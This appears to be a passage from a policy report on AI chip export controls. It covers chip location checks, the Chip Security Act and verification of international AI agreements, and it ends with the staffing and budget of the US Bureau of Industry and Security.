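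Nvidia has been less definite about location checks. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, quotes the company as calling a software version "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, but did not confirm whether this would help against smuggling. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act's requirements as untested and possibly unworkable.

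Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, gives a different account of what Nvidia said in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the requirements with Nvidia's representatives, they answered, in effect, "of course we can do it". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, but his account became easier to believe when Nvidia announced, less than three weeks after the article appeared, that it would make foreign cloud companies verify their chips' locations.

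The industry association still has a point, because a tool that works for cooperative customers may fail against an owner who wants to cheat. The trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it. Nvidia's new requirement could offer a way out by letting outside testers try to fool the system at a few willing data centers before BIS relies on it.

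### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some form of check compulsory for exported AI chips. It isn't law yet, but congressional leaders have agreed to put it in the defense bill, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports. Its sponsors have already loosened it. The original bill of May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision from that July, extended the deadline to a year and allowed several kinds of evidence:

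| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | Fake equipment; chips moved after the visit |
| Certificates from an American-headquartered company that controls the chips | Depends on the company's own controls |
| Delay checks through landmark servers | Can't see chips in storage; the key must stay secret |
| Another method that Commerce finds reliable | Depends on Commerce's judgment |

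A June 2026 version from the House Rules Committee (2026) keeps the one-year deadline and requires Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments. If the president signs a similar text this month, the deadline will be December 2027.

The evidence BIS decides to accept will matter more than the deadline. If it accepts a yearly audit by someone the seller picks, the Act may change little, because the Supermicro defendants allegedly fooled this kind of audit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that delay checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae. MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade. BIS could reasonably require delay checks for every large data center and keep audits for chips in storage or chips that can't connect to the internet.

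The July 2025 draft would also require exporters to tell BIS promptly if they obtain credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or undergone tampering. An exporter that never checks will seldom obtain such information, so the usefulness of this duty depends on the quality of the checks. Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, but the draft doesn't require it to. Without that record, BIS would have trouble noticing chips that had never responded to a check.

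### Chips that prove or enforce limits

A *hardware-enabled mechanism* can report on a chip's work as well as its location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data going in and out would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about the AI chip's work. A developer could then prove that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the model itself. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

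The processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a large training run without a safety test. Petrie and colleagues would let different parties set the rules in different cases, from the chip's owner to a group of governments. They want the whole design to be open to inspection so that rival countries could trust it, perhaps as part of an international agreement. The AI chip might also stop working unless the processor received a software update about every three months.

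Other designs rely on licenses. In one that RAND describes, a chip whose digital license has expired falls to 1 percent of its normal speed. James Petrie has separately proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which would stop an essential part of it when the license ran out. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use

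10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 percent of them

That is a small share, but Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by readiness. The table gives the ones most relevant here.

| Readiness | Mechanisms | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection; cloud billing records; analysis of trade data | Staff, and coverage of every site and provider |
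| Near term | Location checks in software; chip registries; identity checks that use existing security features | Engineering, and tests against dishonest owners |
| Needs research | Secure counters of a chip's operations; guarantee processors; license-based off-switches; location checks with strong tamper resistance | Working prototypes |
| Speculative | Training runs that several parties must approve; limits on data speed built into chips | A detailed design, and for data limits, an answer to training across distant sites |

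These ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. Fleet Intelligence suggests that software location checks are now ready for cooperative customers. The other near-term and research items still need a lot of work. For example, the H100 has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for finding faults and are accessible through the chip's firmware. An owner with a reason to hide a training run might be able to alter the count.

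Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into chips, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If they started in January 2027, the controls would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. In Ansari's pessimistic case, the United States and its allies lose their hold over chip manufacturing by about 2032, so even the fastest schedule would be slightly late. In the optimistic case, they keep it until about 2036. The study doesn't estimate what these controls would cost, which anyone deciding whether to fund them would need to know.

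### The dispute over built-in controls

One objection is that any new function can introduce a security hole. Reber objects that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", which is a strong argument against secret access, but a location check doesn't need any. The method can be public, and the reply reveals nothing about the data on the chip. Nvidia has published Fleet Intelligence's code and says the software only reads information and can't shut down a chip, according to HWSW's *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát*. But the published code covers only the customer's program, not the circuits and firmware that protect the key, so Nvidia should open those to independent testers as well.

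Shut-off switches deserve more suspicion, because whoever issued the licenses or updates could stop data centers in another country during a dispute. Anyone who stole the signing key might be able to do the same. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving anyone this power, however good the engineering is. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce the risk of abuse, but nobody has worked out the details of such an arrangement.

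The July 2025 draft of the Act includes a clause meant to calm these fears. It states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a *geofence* (a function that stops a chip working outside an approved area) or a location check built into the hardware. The clause doesn't ban these features, so Commerce might still require one under another law. Foreign buyers also have reason to wonder whether stricter rules will follow. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Act left that out, but Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a license before connecting. Congress would reassure buyers more by forbidding remote shut-off in the location law and debating Foster's idea separately.

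American companies also worry about losing foreign sales. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify chip locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like something Washington controls. Sales to China are a small part of this worry now, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there. The companies worry more about customers in places such as Southeast Asia and the Gulf, where Huawei could offer chips without American tracking, though its chips are slower and it has fewer to sell.

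Easier access could make up for some of the lost trust. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes simpler export rules for chips with good security features, except in countries such as China and Russia. BIS took a similar approach in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which offered some foreign data centers special authorization if they could show that their chips hadn't left the country. The July 2025 draft of the Act would let Commerce offer faster licensing for chips with improved security. It would also require Commerce to compare foreign chips with American ones every year. Commerce could then waive the Act's requirements if foreign competition were defeating their purpose and an attempt to extend US controls to the foreign chips had failed. These provisions answer much of the objection, provided that Commerce does issue licenses faster.

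Older chips are the hardest problem to solve with engineering. Nvidia could extend its software to more of them, and researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s. But the owner has to install the update, and someone with smuggled chips has good reason not to. Location checks also can't recover chips already smuggled into China, and controls built into new designs would not cover existing chips. The older stock will matter less as faster chips replace it, but for several years BIS will have to track much of it through sales records and site visits.

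## Verifying agreements between countries

Under export controls, the US government can block chip sales to a buyer who won't accept its checks. It would have much less power under an international agreement to limit AI. China would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centers, and it would be very unlikely to do so unless the United States did the same. No such agreement exists, so nobody does this verification work yet, but researchers have described it in some detail.

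Each side would worry about spying. An inspector who checks how a company trained a model could learn the company's most valuable secrets, and a list of data centers could be used as a list of military targets. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so countries may also accept sharing the locations of data centers. Secrets about models are harder to share, because a rival could profit from them immediately.

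A rival government also has to trust the evidence. BIS might accept a location report from an Nvidia chip, but Chinese officials would ask who designed the chip, who made it and who holds its keys.

### Four ways to cheat

A verifier has to establish whether declared chips are used as their owner says and whether the owner has declared all its chips. Baker and colleagues split each question in two, giving four ways to cheat. A state could describe a training run falsely. It could describe the run truthfully but break a rule, for instance by including banned biological data, and hope that nobody notices. It could run an unreported job in a data center that inspectors know about, or it could hide a data center altogether.

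A state that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are worst at catching. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false descriptions but only 20 percent of hidden data centers, they have about a 20 percent chance of catching a careful cheat, and hiring more people to check descriptions wouldn't raise that chance.

A narrower agreement would need fewer checks. If each side promised only to run safety tests on the models it declares, inspectors wouldn't have to search for hidden data centers, though they would learn nothing about undeclared models.

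### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six layers of checks, three based on technology and three on people. Each layer would address all four ways to cheat, so if one failed, the others could still catch a violation.

Chip security engineers would handle the checks built into the chips. A chip could sign a record of the code and data that produced a model, which would give inspectors more information than any outside measurement. But the rival state may have designed or made the chip, so engineers would have to take samples apart and compare the circuits with the published design. If they found a flaw, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

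A separate device beside the chip, such as the guarantee processor, would be easier to replace, and rival states could build it together. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each bloc of countries could supply its own processor, and the device would lock itself if the two disagreed. Each bloc would have to trust the enclosure around the processors, but not the other bloc's processor. Staff from each major bloc would also watch the factories. If they tested one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of 1,000 bad devices.

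Network engineers would install the second layer, taps that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. A machine-learning researcher would then check whether the sample fits the job the owner declared. The owner would have to leave this traffic unencrypted or share the key, and either would make theft easier. To capture all the traffic, engineers would need to redesign hardware that manufacturers sometimes package with the chip.

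Sensors would make up the third technical layer. A power analyst would estimate from electricity use how much computing a data center did, then subtract what its declared jobs used. A machine-learning researcher would check those jobs by rerunning random parts and comparing the results. The main weakness is the margin of error. If the analyst can measure the work of 10,000 H100s to within 5 percent, the owner could hide the work of 500 chips. At half their 8-bit speed, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 23 days. That is a little under a third of the computing that DeepSeek needed for V3.

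The reruns must be done on computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose a building where the verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected state guards the exits and controls what information leaves. The verifier might receive only a pass or fail result.

The other three layers depend on how many people know about a large AI project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to Gemini. Staff of a whistleblower program would meet employees regularly and in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence those employees. Interviewers would question employees and look for contradictions, keeping to agreed topics to protect secrets. A government could defeat both methods by using a small, loyal and closely watched team, and this will get easier as AI does more of the research.

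Intelligence analysts can look for violations without the other country's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But if an intelligence agency won't reveal its sources, other governments may not believe its findings.

Most of these layers also need ordinary inspectors. They would track random samples of chips from the factory until the chips are destroyed, and check whether anyone had tampered with the sensors or cameras.

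### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues judge that states could start using the people-based layers with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until engineers solve many problems. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They estimated that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately, and that governments could set up a chip registry within a year. Secure location checks inside chips were at least two years away, and most other methods needed years of research.

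Two years later, Nvidia has a working location check, but nobody has shown that it would work against a government that controls the building and can open the chips.

One of Scher and Thiergart's more practical ideas is to limit the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Engineers could link 128 chips at high speed but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still send out text but couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code. The idea will work less well if developers learn to train models over slow connections, which they are trying to do.

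Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and asked which measures would fail first as dangerous models needed less computing. They expect the search for hidden data centers to fail first. They think inspectors could track new chips, because so few factories make them, and could control chips at known sites, because somebody can cut the power as a last resort. Relying on cutting the power is a low standard for control, since few governments would sign an agreement if the only reliable check was to switch off their data centers.

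Satellite images are good for finding large data centers. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. It missed all the smaller ones, but the test included only four.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training with more than 10^24 operations. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach that limit if its chips ran at half their 8-bit speed.

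| H100s | Power | Time to reach the limit | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Cooling towers or very large chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

A satellite analyst would therefore have little chance of spotting a cluster that could break the ban in 12 days. Sales records may help more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. They couldn't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state worked hard to conceal it.

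Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to focus on tracking chips from the factory onward. That would work well for new chips, but existing ones would still have to be found or declared. A Chinese company with smuggled chips would have to admit to having them, so negotiators might need to offer an amnesty.

The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were not developed independently. Aaron Scher co-wrote both the survey and the draft treaty, and Koopmanschap and Barten took much of their control system from the draft treaty.

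### Who would work for an international body

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Their draft agreement is stricter than most proposals. It would require approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and would require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. An agreement this strict would need nearly every kind of specialist.

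The United States and China would form the first governing council. A technical body under them would coordinate the work, and national staff would do some of it.

| Task in the draft | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Follow new chips through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data center | Semiconductor engineers; inspectors at factories and shipping points |
| Check continuously what declared chips are doing | Resident inspectors; power and network analysts |
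| Read the code and data for a monitored training run before it starts | Machine-learning researchers |
| Check that nobody is doing banned research | Interviewers; auditors placed inside high-risk organizations |
| Combine declarations, intelligence and whistleblowers' reports | Intelligence analysts; staff who protect sources |
| Search suspected sites at short notice | Inspectors whom both sides have approved |

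A rough estimate shows how many resident inspectors this could take. A 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325. It takes about five people to keep one inspector on duty around the clock. With one American and one Chinese inspector always present at every site, the total would be

335 × 2 × 5 = 3,350 inspectors at the low end

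1,325 × 2 × 5 = 13,250 inspectors at the high end

Many of these data centers hold no AI chips, and cameras could keep watch at night, so the real need might be far smaller. But the estimate leaves out chip factories and all smaller sites.

The draft's procedure for suspected hidden sites has an obvious flaw. When the council calls for a "challenge inspection", the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so at the start China and the United States could each block any inspection on their own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, and both countries would still have their intelligence services, but neither could force a search. If the council had more members, it could let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority voted against it.

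Taiwan's chip factories present a diplomatic problem because China would object to treating Taiwan as a country. The IAEA already inspects the island's nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States, and one proposal is to use a similar arrangement for the chip factories.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

According to figures that Scher and colleagues cite, the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. That number of facilities is within the estimated range for large data centers, so there is precedent for inspecting that many sites. There is also precedent for permanent inspectors, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant.

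Many of the IAEA's methods would also work for data centers. A seal can show that nobody has opened a server rack since the last visit, as it can for a container of uranium. Inspectors could visit data centers during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Random sampling also works for chips, as long as inspectors know how many there should be.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails when inspectors need to determine what the equipment is used for. They can measure a uranium sample's enrichment to see how close it is to weapons grade, but an H100 that has trained a banned model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh trucks leaving certain missile factories, and sometimes X-ray them, without entering the factories. That wouldn't work at a data center, because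 the operator can send a finished model out over a cable.

Commercial secrets are also a bigger obstacle than they are for the IAEA. The IAEA has to protect industrial secrets too, but data centers hold the private data of many companies and their customers. For monitored training runs, the draft would let the technical body's staff read all the code and training data. The draft requires supervision and a log of everything staff open, but they can still remember a clever method they read.

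The speed of change may be the most important difference. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years. Scher and colleagues use the low estimate of progress in training, a threefold saving in operations each year. Over five years, that is a reduction of

3^5 = 243 times

To keep pace, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21, below the level at which the draft begins to monitor training. The draft provides for reviews every three years. In an emergency, the technical body's director can lower the limits immediately, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. If the limits were lowered, inspectors would have to cover many more sites, perhaps within weeks.

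### Training people before there is a treaty

Governments may suddenly decide that they want an agreement. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which even rival powers cooperated fairly quickly. The draft treaty would give countries 120 days to find their AI chips and move them to declared sites. That isn't enough time to train a chip security engineer, let alone develop a sensor and test it against people trying to fool it. If governments wait until then to start this work, they will have interviewers and intelligence analysts but few instruments they can trust.

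Starting early would cost little compared with replacing millions of chips. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for work on guarantee processors in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for chip-based mechanisms after an announcement in 2025. They recommend building prototypes and running pilots, then inviting the best security teams to attack them, before starting mass production. The UK AI Security Institute has already run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a data privacy nonprofit, to test AI models without exposing confidential information.

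Even experienced security researchers would have to learn a new way of working. They can usually trust somebody, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider, but a verifier has to assume that the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user may all be helping their government to cheat.

The most common doubt is whether the political will exists, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet for their agreement. The best reply is that many of the skills people would learn for this work would be useful without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart note that many of the same methods can check compliance with domestic rules. An analyst who can tell from power records how much AI training a company did could help the EU enforce its AI Act, and an inspector who can spot a fake server would be valuable to BIS right away.

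Better training methods reduce the computing needed to produce a given model, which weakens the case for exempting small clusters. The draft agreement leaves clusters of 16 H100s alone partly because they would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If computing needs keep falling threefold each year, then two years from now the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in less than three months.

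Scher and colleagues propose banning research into more efficient training. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But they concede that a small group with ordinary computers might escape notice, and a ban would mean monitoring researchers as well as computers.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given ability forever. Their more modest aim is to use verification to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defenses against what those models can do. This seems more achievable, and it makes training inspectors early more urgent. Inspectors can do the most good while dangerous models still need thousands of chips, because they will have far too many places to search once a few dozen are enough.

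## Recruiting and keeping the staff

Any government that wants to train inspectors before a treaty exists will hire from the same small pool as agencies that can't fill the jobs they have now. BIS had money for 585 positions in fiscal 2024, and 52 were vacant at the end of the year, according to GAO. The agency had grown by 182 positions since 2013, but 104 of those went to a new office that screens foreign technology entering the United States, such as software in Chinese cars. Work on exports gained only 77, nearly all in enforcement.

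### How many people have left

Several sources report that about 20 percent of the staff have since left, but their figures cover different groups. In the July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren applied the figure to the whole Commerce Department and cited GAO. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) shows that 21 percent of the department's employees left in 2025. The department also hired people that year, so its staff shrank by only 14 percent. GAO gives no separate figure for BIS.

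Bloomberg's April 2026 article in Transport Topics used data from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civilian workforce, to show that BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19 percent. This fits GAO's audit, since 585 positions less 52 vacancies leaves 533 people, and 101 is 19 percent of 533.

| Group | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 2025 | 21% | Everyone who left |
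| Commerce Department, 2025 | 14% | Fall in staff after new hiring |
| BIS, 2024 to April 2026 | 19% | Fall in staff after new hiring |
| BIS licensing and rulemaking branch, by April 2026 | Nearly 20% | People who left, whether or not BIS replaced them |

BIS lost about a fifth of its staff. It seems to have shrunk faster than the Commerce Department, although the BIS figure covers a few more months. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that most major agencies lost more than 10 percent of their staff in 2025.

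About 40 people left the licensing and rulemaking branch of BIS, and about 40 more left the office that screens foreign technology, which lost half its staff. BIS had a net loss of 101 people overall, compared with about 80 departures from these two groups, so enforcement probably lost fewer people. The comparison is rough because BIS may have replaced some of those who left.

The loss of experience may matter more than the numbers. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in the licensing branch changed hands after the start of 2025, some of them more than once. Matthew Borman, who had been with the department for over 30 years, left in February 2025, as did Eileen Albanese, a veteran director who had helped write the AI chip controls. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled people left in 18 months, including "our key expert on chips". An office that worked with allies on export controls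 is empty, according to Bloomberg. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that many left because they were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked.

### Planning without a plan

BIS last planned its staffing across the whole agency in 2016. The plan was supposed to guide the budgets for fiscal 2018 to 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in any of them. BIS couldn't explain what had happened because the employees who had worked on the plan had left.

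In a new assessment in March 2024, BIS concluded that it needed more enforcement staff and technical experts. When GAO asked for the analysis behind the assessment, BIS didn't provide the model it had used. Officials said that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from looking beyond the next budget.

BIS's budget is unpredictable. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for the agency, more than a tenth of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. This makes a staffing plan more necessary, because the agency has to know which jobs to fill first when money arrives and which to protect when it doesn't. Without a plan, nobody outside BIS can judge whether its latest request is the right size.

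### A much larger budget

For fiscal 2027, BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. The additions include 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, 38 specialized engineers and 40 export control officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). Another 40 positions would support investigations that can lead to tariffs.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full amount requested. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), released on November 12, would provide about $414 million. The previous year's figures show how much a request can be cut.

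| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS request | $303 million | $450 million |
| House committee | $303 million | $450 million |
| Senate committee | $211 million | $414 million |
| Final | $235 million | Undecided |

The final 2026 figure was much closer to the Senate's. This time the two committees are only $36 million apart, and even the Senate's amount would be a 76 percent increase.

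BIS doesn't yet have the money for most of the new jobs. A stopgap law keeps government spending at roughly 2026 levels through December 11 (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). Another stopgap into February or March looks likely (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The White House has reportedly suggested March 31, which would leave BIS without that money for the first half of the fiscal year.

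Democrats take control of Congress in January and may rewrite the spending bills. They are unlikely to single out BIS for cuts, since Warren and other Democrats objected when the White House withheld the bureau's money in 2025.

Hiring will be harder than getting the money. About 430 people worked at BIS in April 2026, so filling 1,077 positions would mean hiring about 645 more and replacing everyone who left in the meantime. BIS had hoped to add 100 people by July, which would only have returned it to its 2024 size. The Senate draft would help a little by letting BIS keep $94 million until it is spent, rather than lose what remains at the end of the year if hiring is slow.

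The request also heavily favors enforcement. In July Kessler told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. According to his figures, as reported by Mondaq, the request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, which is about five-sixths of the total increase. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres 2026) puts enforcement lower, at about $255 million, which is still more than half the budget. The law firm Sheppard Mullin also concludes that the increase is almost entirely for enforcement rather than licensing support.

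More agents would help stop smuggling, but 290 new ones will also produce many more criminal cases. The 38 engineers are supposed to testify in those cases as well as give technical opinions on licenses. Unless BIS reserves some of the engineers' time for licensing, trials with fixed dates will take priority over license applications. I would hire fewer agents and more engineers and licensing officers.

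### The research field

Outside government, the field was tiny at the last count. 80,000 Hours estimated that in mid-2023 about 10 to 20 people worked full-time on compute governance projects, and another 3 to 12 were forecasting AI progress from hardware trends. It based the estimate on asking some people in the field and adding up those it already knew of, then allowed for uncertainty at the upper end.

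The count covers only people concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, so it leaves out most trade lawyers, export control specialists and company compliance staff, as well as the people who run the research organizations. The guide still gave the same figure in July 2026, and no newer count has turned up. The field has probably grown, given how many researchers have published on smuggling, chip security and verification since the count was made. Even if it has tripled, it would have fewer than 100 people, and BIS wants to hire 38 engineers in one year.

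### Matching backgrounds to jobs

How much technical knowledge people need depends on the job, so experts disagree about it less than they seem to. 80,000 Hours says in its guide to hardware careers that the most useful expertise takes years of studying or working with chips. In its guide to technical governance, it says that people with a computer science degree often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington. A legislator's aide, for example, has to understand why a threshold is easy to evade, while a licensing engineer may have to judge whether an order for China would use up factory capacity that American customers need.

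The table gives typical requirements in the United States. Individual jobs differ.

| Background | Suitable jobs | What to learn next | Citizenship and clearance | Typical way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Draft thresholds; assess licenses; design guarantee processors | Export rules; writing for non-engineers | Citizenship for BIS, clearance for classified files; often neither for research | Several years at a chip company, then a fellowship or direct hire |
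| Computer security | Attack location checks; build verification equipment | Firmware; defending a device against its owner | Both for intelligence work; often neither for research | Security company, university laboratory or government contractor |
| Cloud operations | Track large rentals; interpret power and network data | Ownership rules; how to total TPP across sites | Usually neither at a commercial provider | Transfer within a cloud company |
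| Law | Write rules; advise exporters; prosecute smugglers | Export control law; basic chip specifications | Citizenship for most federal jobs; rarely needed at law firms | Law firm, agency legal office or prosecutor's office |
| Investigation | BIS agent; officer abroad; company intelligence team | Shipping records; how to test a server | Citizenship for federal agents, often clearance | Police, customs, the military or a bank's compliance team |
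| Regional languages | Trace owners; interview buyers; support inspections | Company registers; how front companies work | Both for intelligence work; often neither for public records | Language degree plus a research or compliance job |
| Economics | Estimate smuggling; predict lost sales and foreign competition | Customs data; chip production | Citizenship for most federal jobs; often neither at think tanks | Research assistant or government analyst |
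| Diplomacy | Get inspectors into foreign sites; negotiate agreements | What inspectors can and can't measure | Both for US diplomats; other countries set their own rules | Foreign ministry or an international agency |

A security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information, is hard to get and takes time. Background investigators ask about relatives and contacts abroad, so someone who grew up speaking Mandarin and has family in China may wait longer than someone who learned it in college. BIS needs such people and may lose them while they wait. It could start them on company registers, customs data and other public records, which have exposed a good deal of chip smuggling without any classified information.

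People without American citizenship can work for many think tanks, companies and universities, or for their own governments. The European Commission's AI Office needs people who can audit training compute, and officials in Singapore and Malaysia can get into warehouses that American agents can't.

### Pay

The federal government's ordinary pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, even for the best engineers and lawyers. Large American law firms raised their starting salaries to $225,000 in late 2023, so a new law graduate explaining a rule to clients can earn more than the official who wrote it.

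Engineers face a similar choice and often give up more, because chip and AI companies pay partly in stock. 80,000 Hours warns that the pay gap between policy work and industry can be substantial and grows with seniority, but it doesn't estimate the gap's size. A 25-year-old engineer may have to take a modest pay cut to work for a government, while someone who has led the design of an AI chip could lose most of their income.

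The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $240,000 a year for each new BIS employee under the Chip Security Act doesn't contradict this, because it is the cost to the government and presumably includes benefits as well as salary.

Higher pay would help BIS recruit, but it might not have prevented many of the recent losses, because a raise can't keep people who are dismissed and does little to keep those who think their work is pointless. Former officials told CBS that the department let Albanese go and that others left because Kessler and Lutnick were blocking their work. Some learned from the *New York Times* that the government would allow Nvidia to sell more advanced chips to China. These former officials are anonymous and are criticizing their old bosses, but Bloomberg also reports that the administration forced some officials out.

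### Ways to fill the gaps

*Fellowships* place specialists in government or a think tank, usually for a year or two. 80,000 Hours considers them among the best ways to enter the field. They suit the offices that write rules and bills, where one engineer can spot a bad definition within weeks. They suit enforcement less well, because a fellow who opened a case would usually leave years before BIS closed it. Fellowships are most useful to BIS if it can offer good fellows permanent jobs.

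After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS used emergency money to create 57 temporary positions, then moved the staff in 56 of them into vacant permanent posts. This suggests that an agency can use temporary money to build a lasting workforce if it has permanent jobs open.

In a *secondment*, an employee works for the government for a while and then returns to the original employer. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, national laboratories and some nonprofits for up to two years at a time, with a possible extension. It doesn't cover ordinary companies, which is inconvenient for BIS because chip companies employ most of the people it needs. But national laboratories are a much better source, because an engineer on loan from Nvidia would be assessing the sales of a company he or she would soon rejoin.

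Special pay makes most sense for a few jobs in which one mistake affects thousands of chips, such as setting thresholds or testing the security of a location check. BIS would need OPM's approval to pay higher salaries in hard-to-fill occupations, and OPM is also short of staff. Its workforce fell by 35 percent between December 2024 and March 2026, according to MeriTalk, and more than half of those who left had at least 11 years of service.

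*Contractors* can start sooner than permanent staff and leave when the work is finished. Intelligence agencies already use them for technical projects, though the contractors still need clearances. BIS could pay a security company to test a location system by attacking it, or to build a better database. It should keep licensing decisions for its own officials and ask whether a contractor also works for exporters. Contractors also take their knowledge with them when the contract ends, which is a problem for an agency that has just lost so many experts.

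A shared technical team could serve BIS, the Defense and Energy Departments, customs and prosecutors. Each may now need to find its own chip engineer to answer the same question. A shared team could determine how fast a chip is or whether an order fits its stated purpose, and each department could then decide how much risk to accept. But a mistake by the team would affect every department at once, so the departments that review licenses should keep at least one engineer of their own who can challenge the team's findings.

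*AI tools* could take over much of the reading. They can already translate company records, match a buyer's name against known aliases and pick out export declarations that make no sense. BIS analysts have been doing a lot of this by hand. If AI saved one hour on each of the 30,500 applications that BIS processed in 2025, and a full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, the saving would be

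30,500 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 17 full-time employees

That is about the number of licensing officers BIS is known to have lost. But an AI system can't visit a warehouse or be cross-examined in court. An experienced officer would still have to check the cases it rated harmless as well as the ones it flagged, or smugglers would learn what kind of application gets through. BIS would also have to keep exporters' secrets and classified files out of systems that weren't approved for them.

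New software doesn't necessarily free up staff. According to Bloomberg, Kessler has a system that speeds up his personal review of licenses, but officers still have to wait for him.

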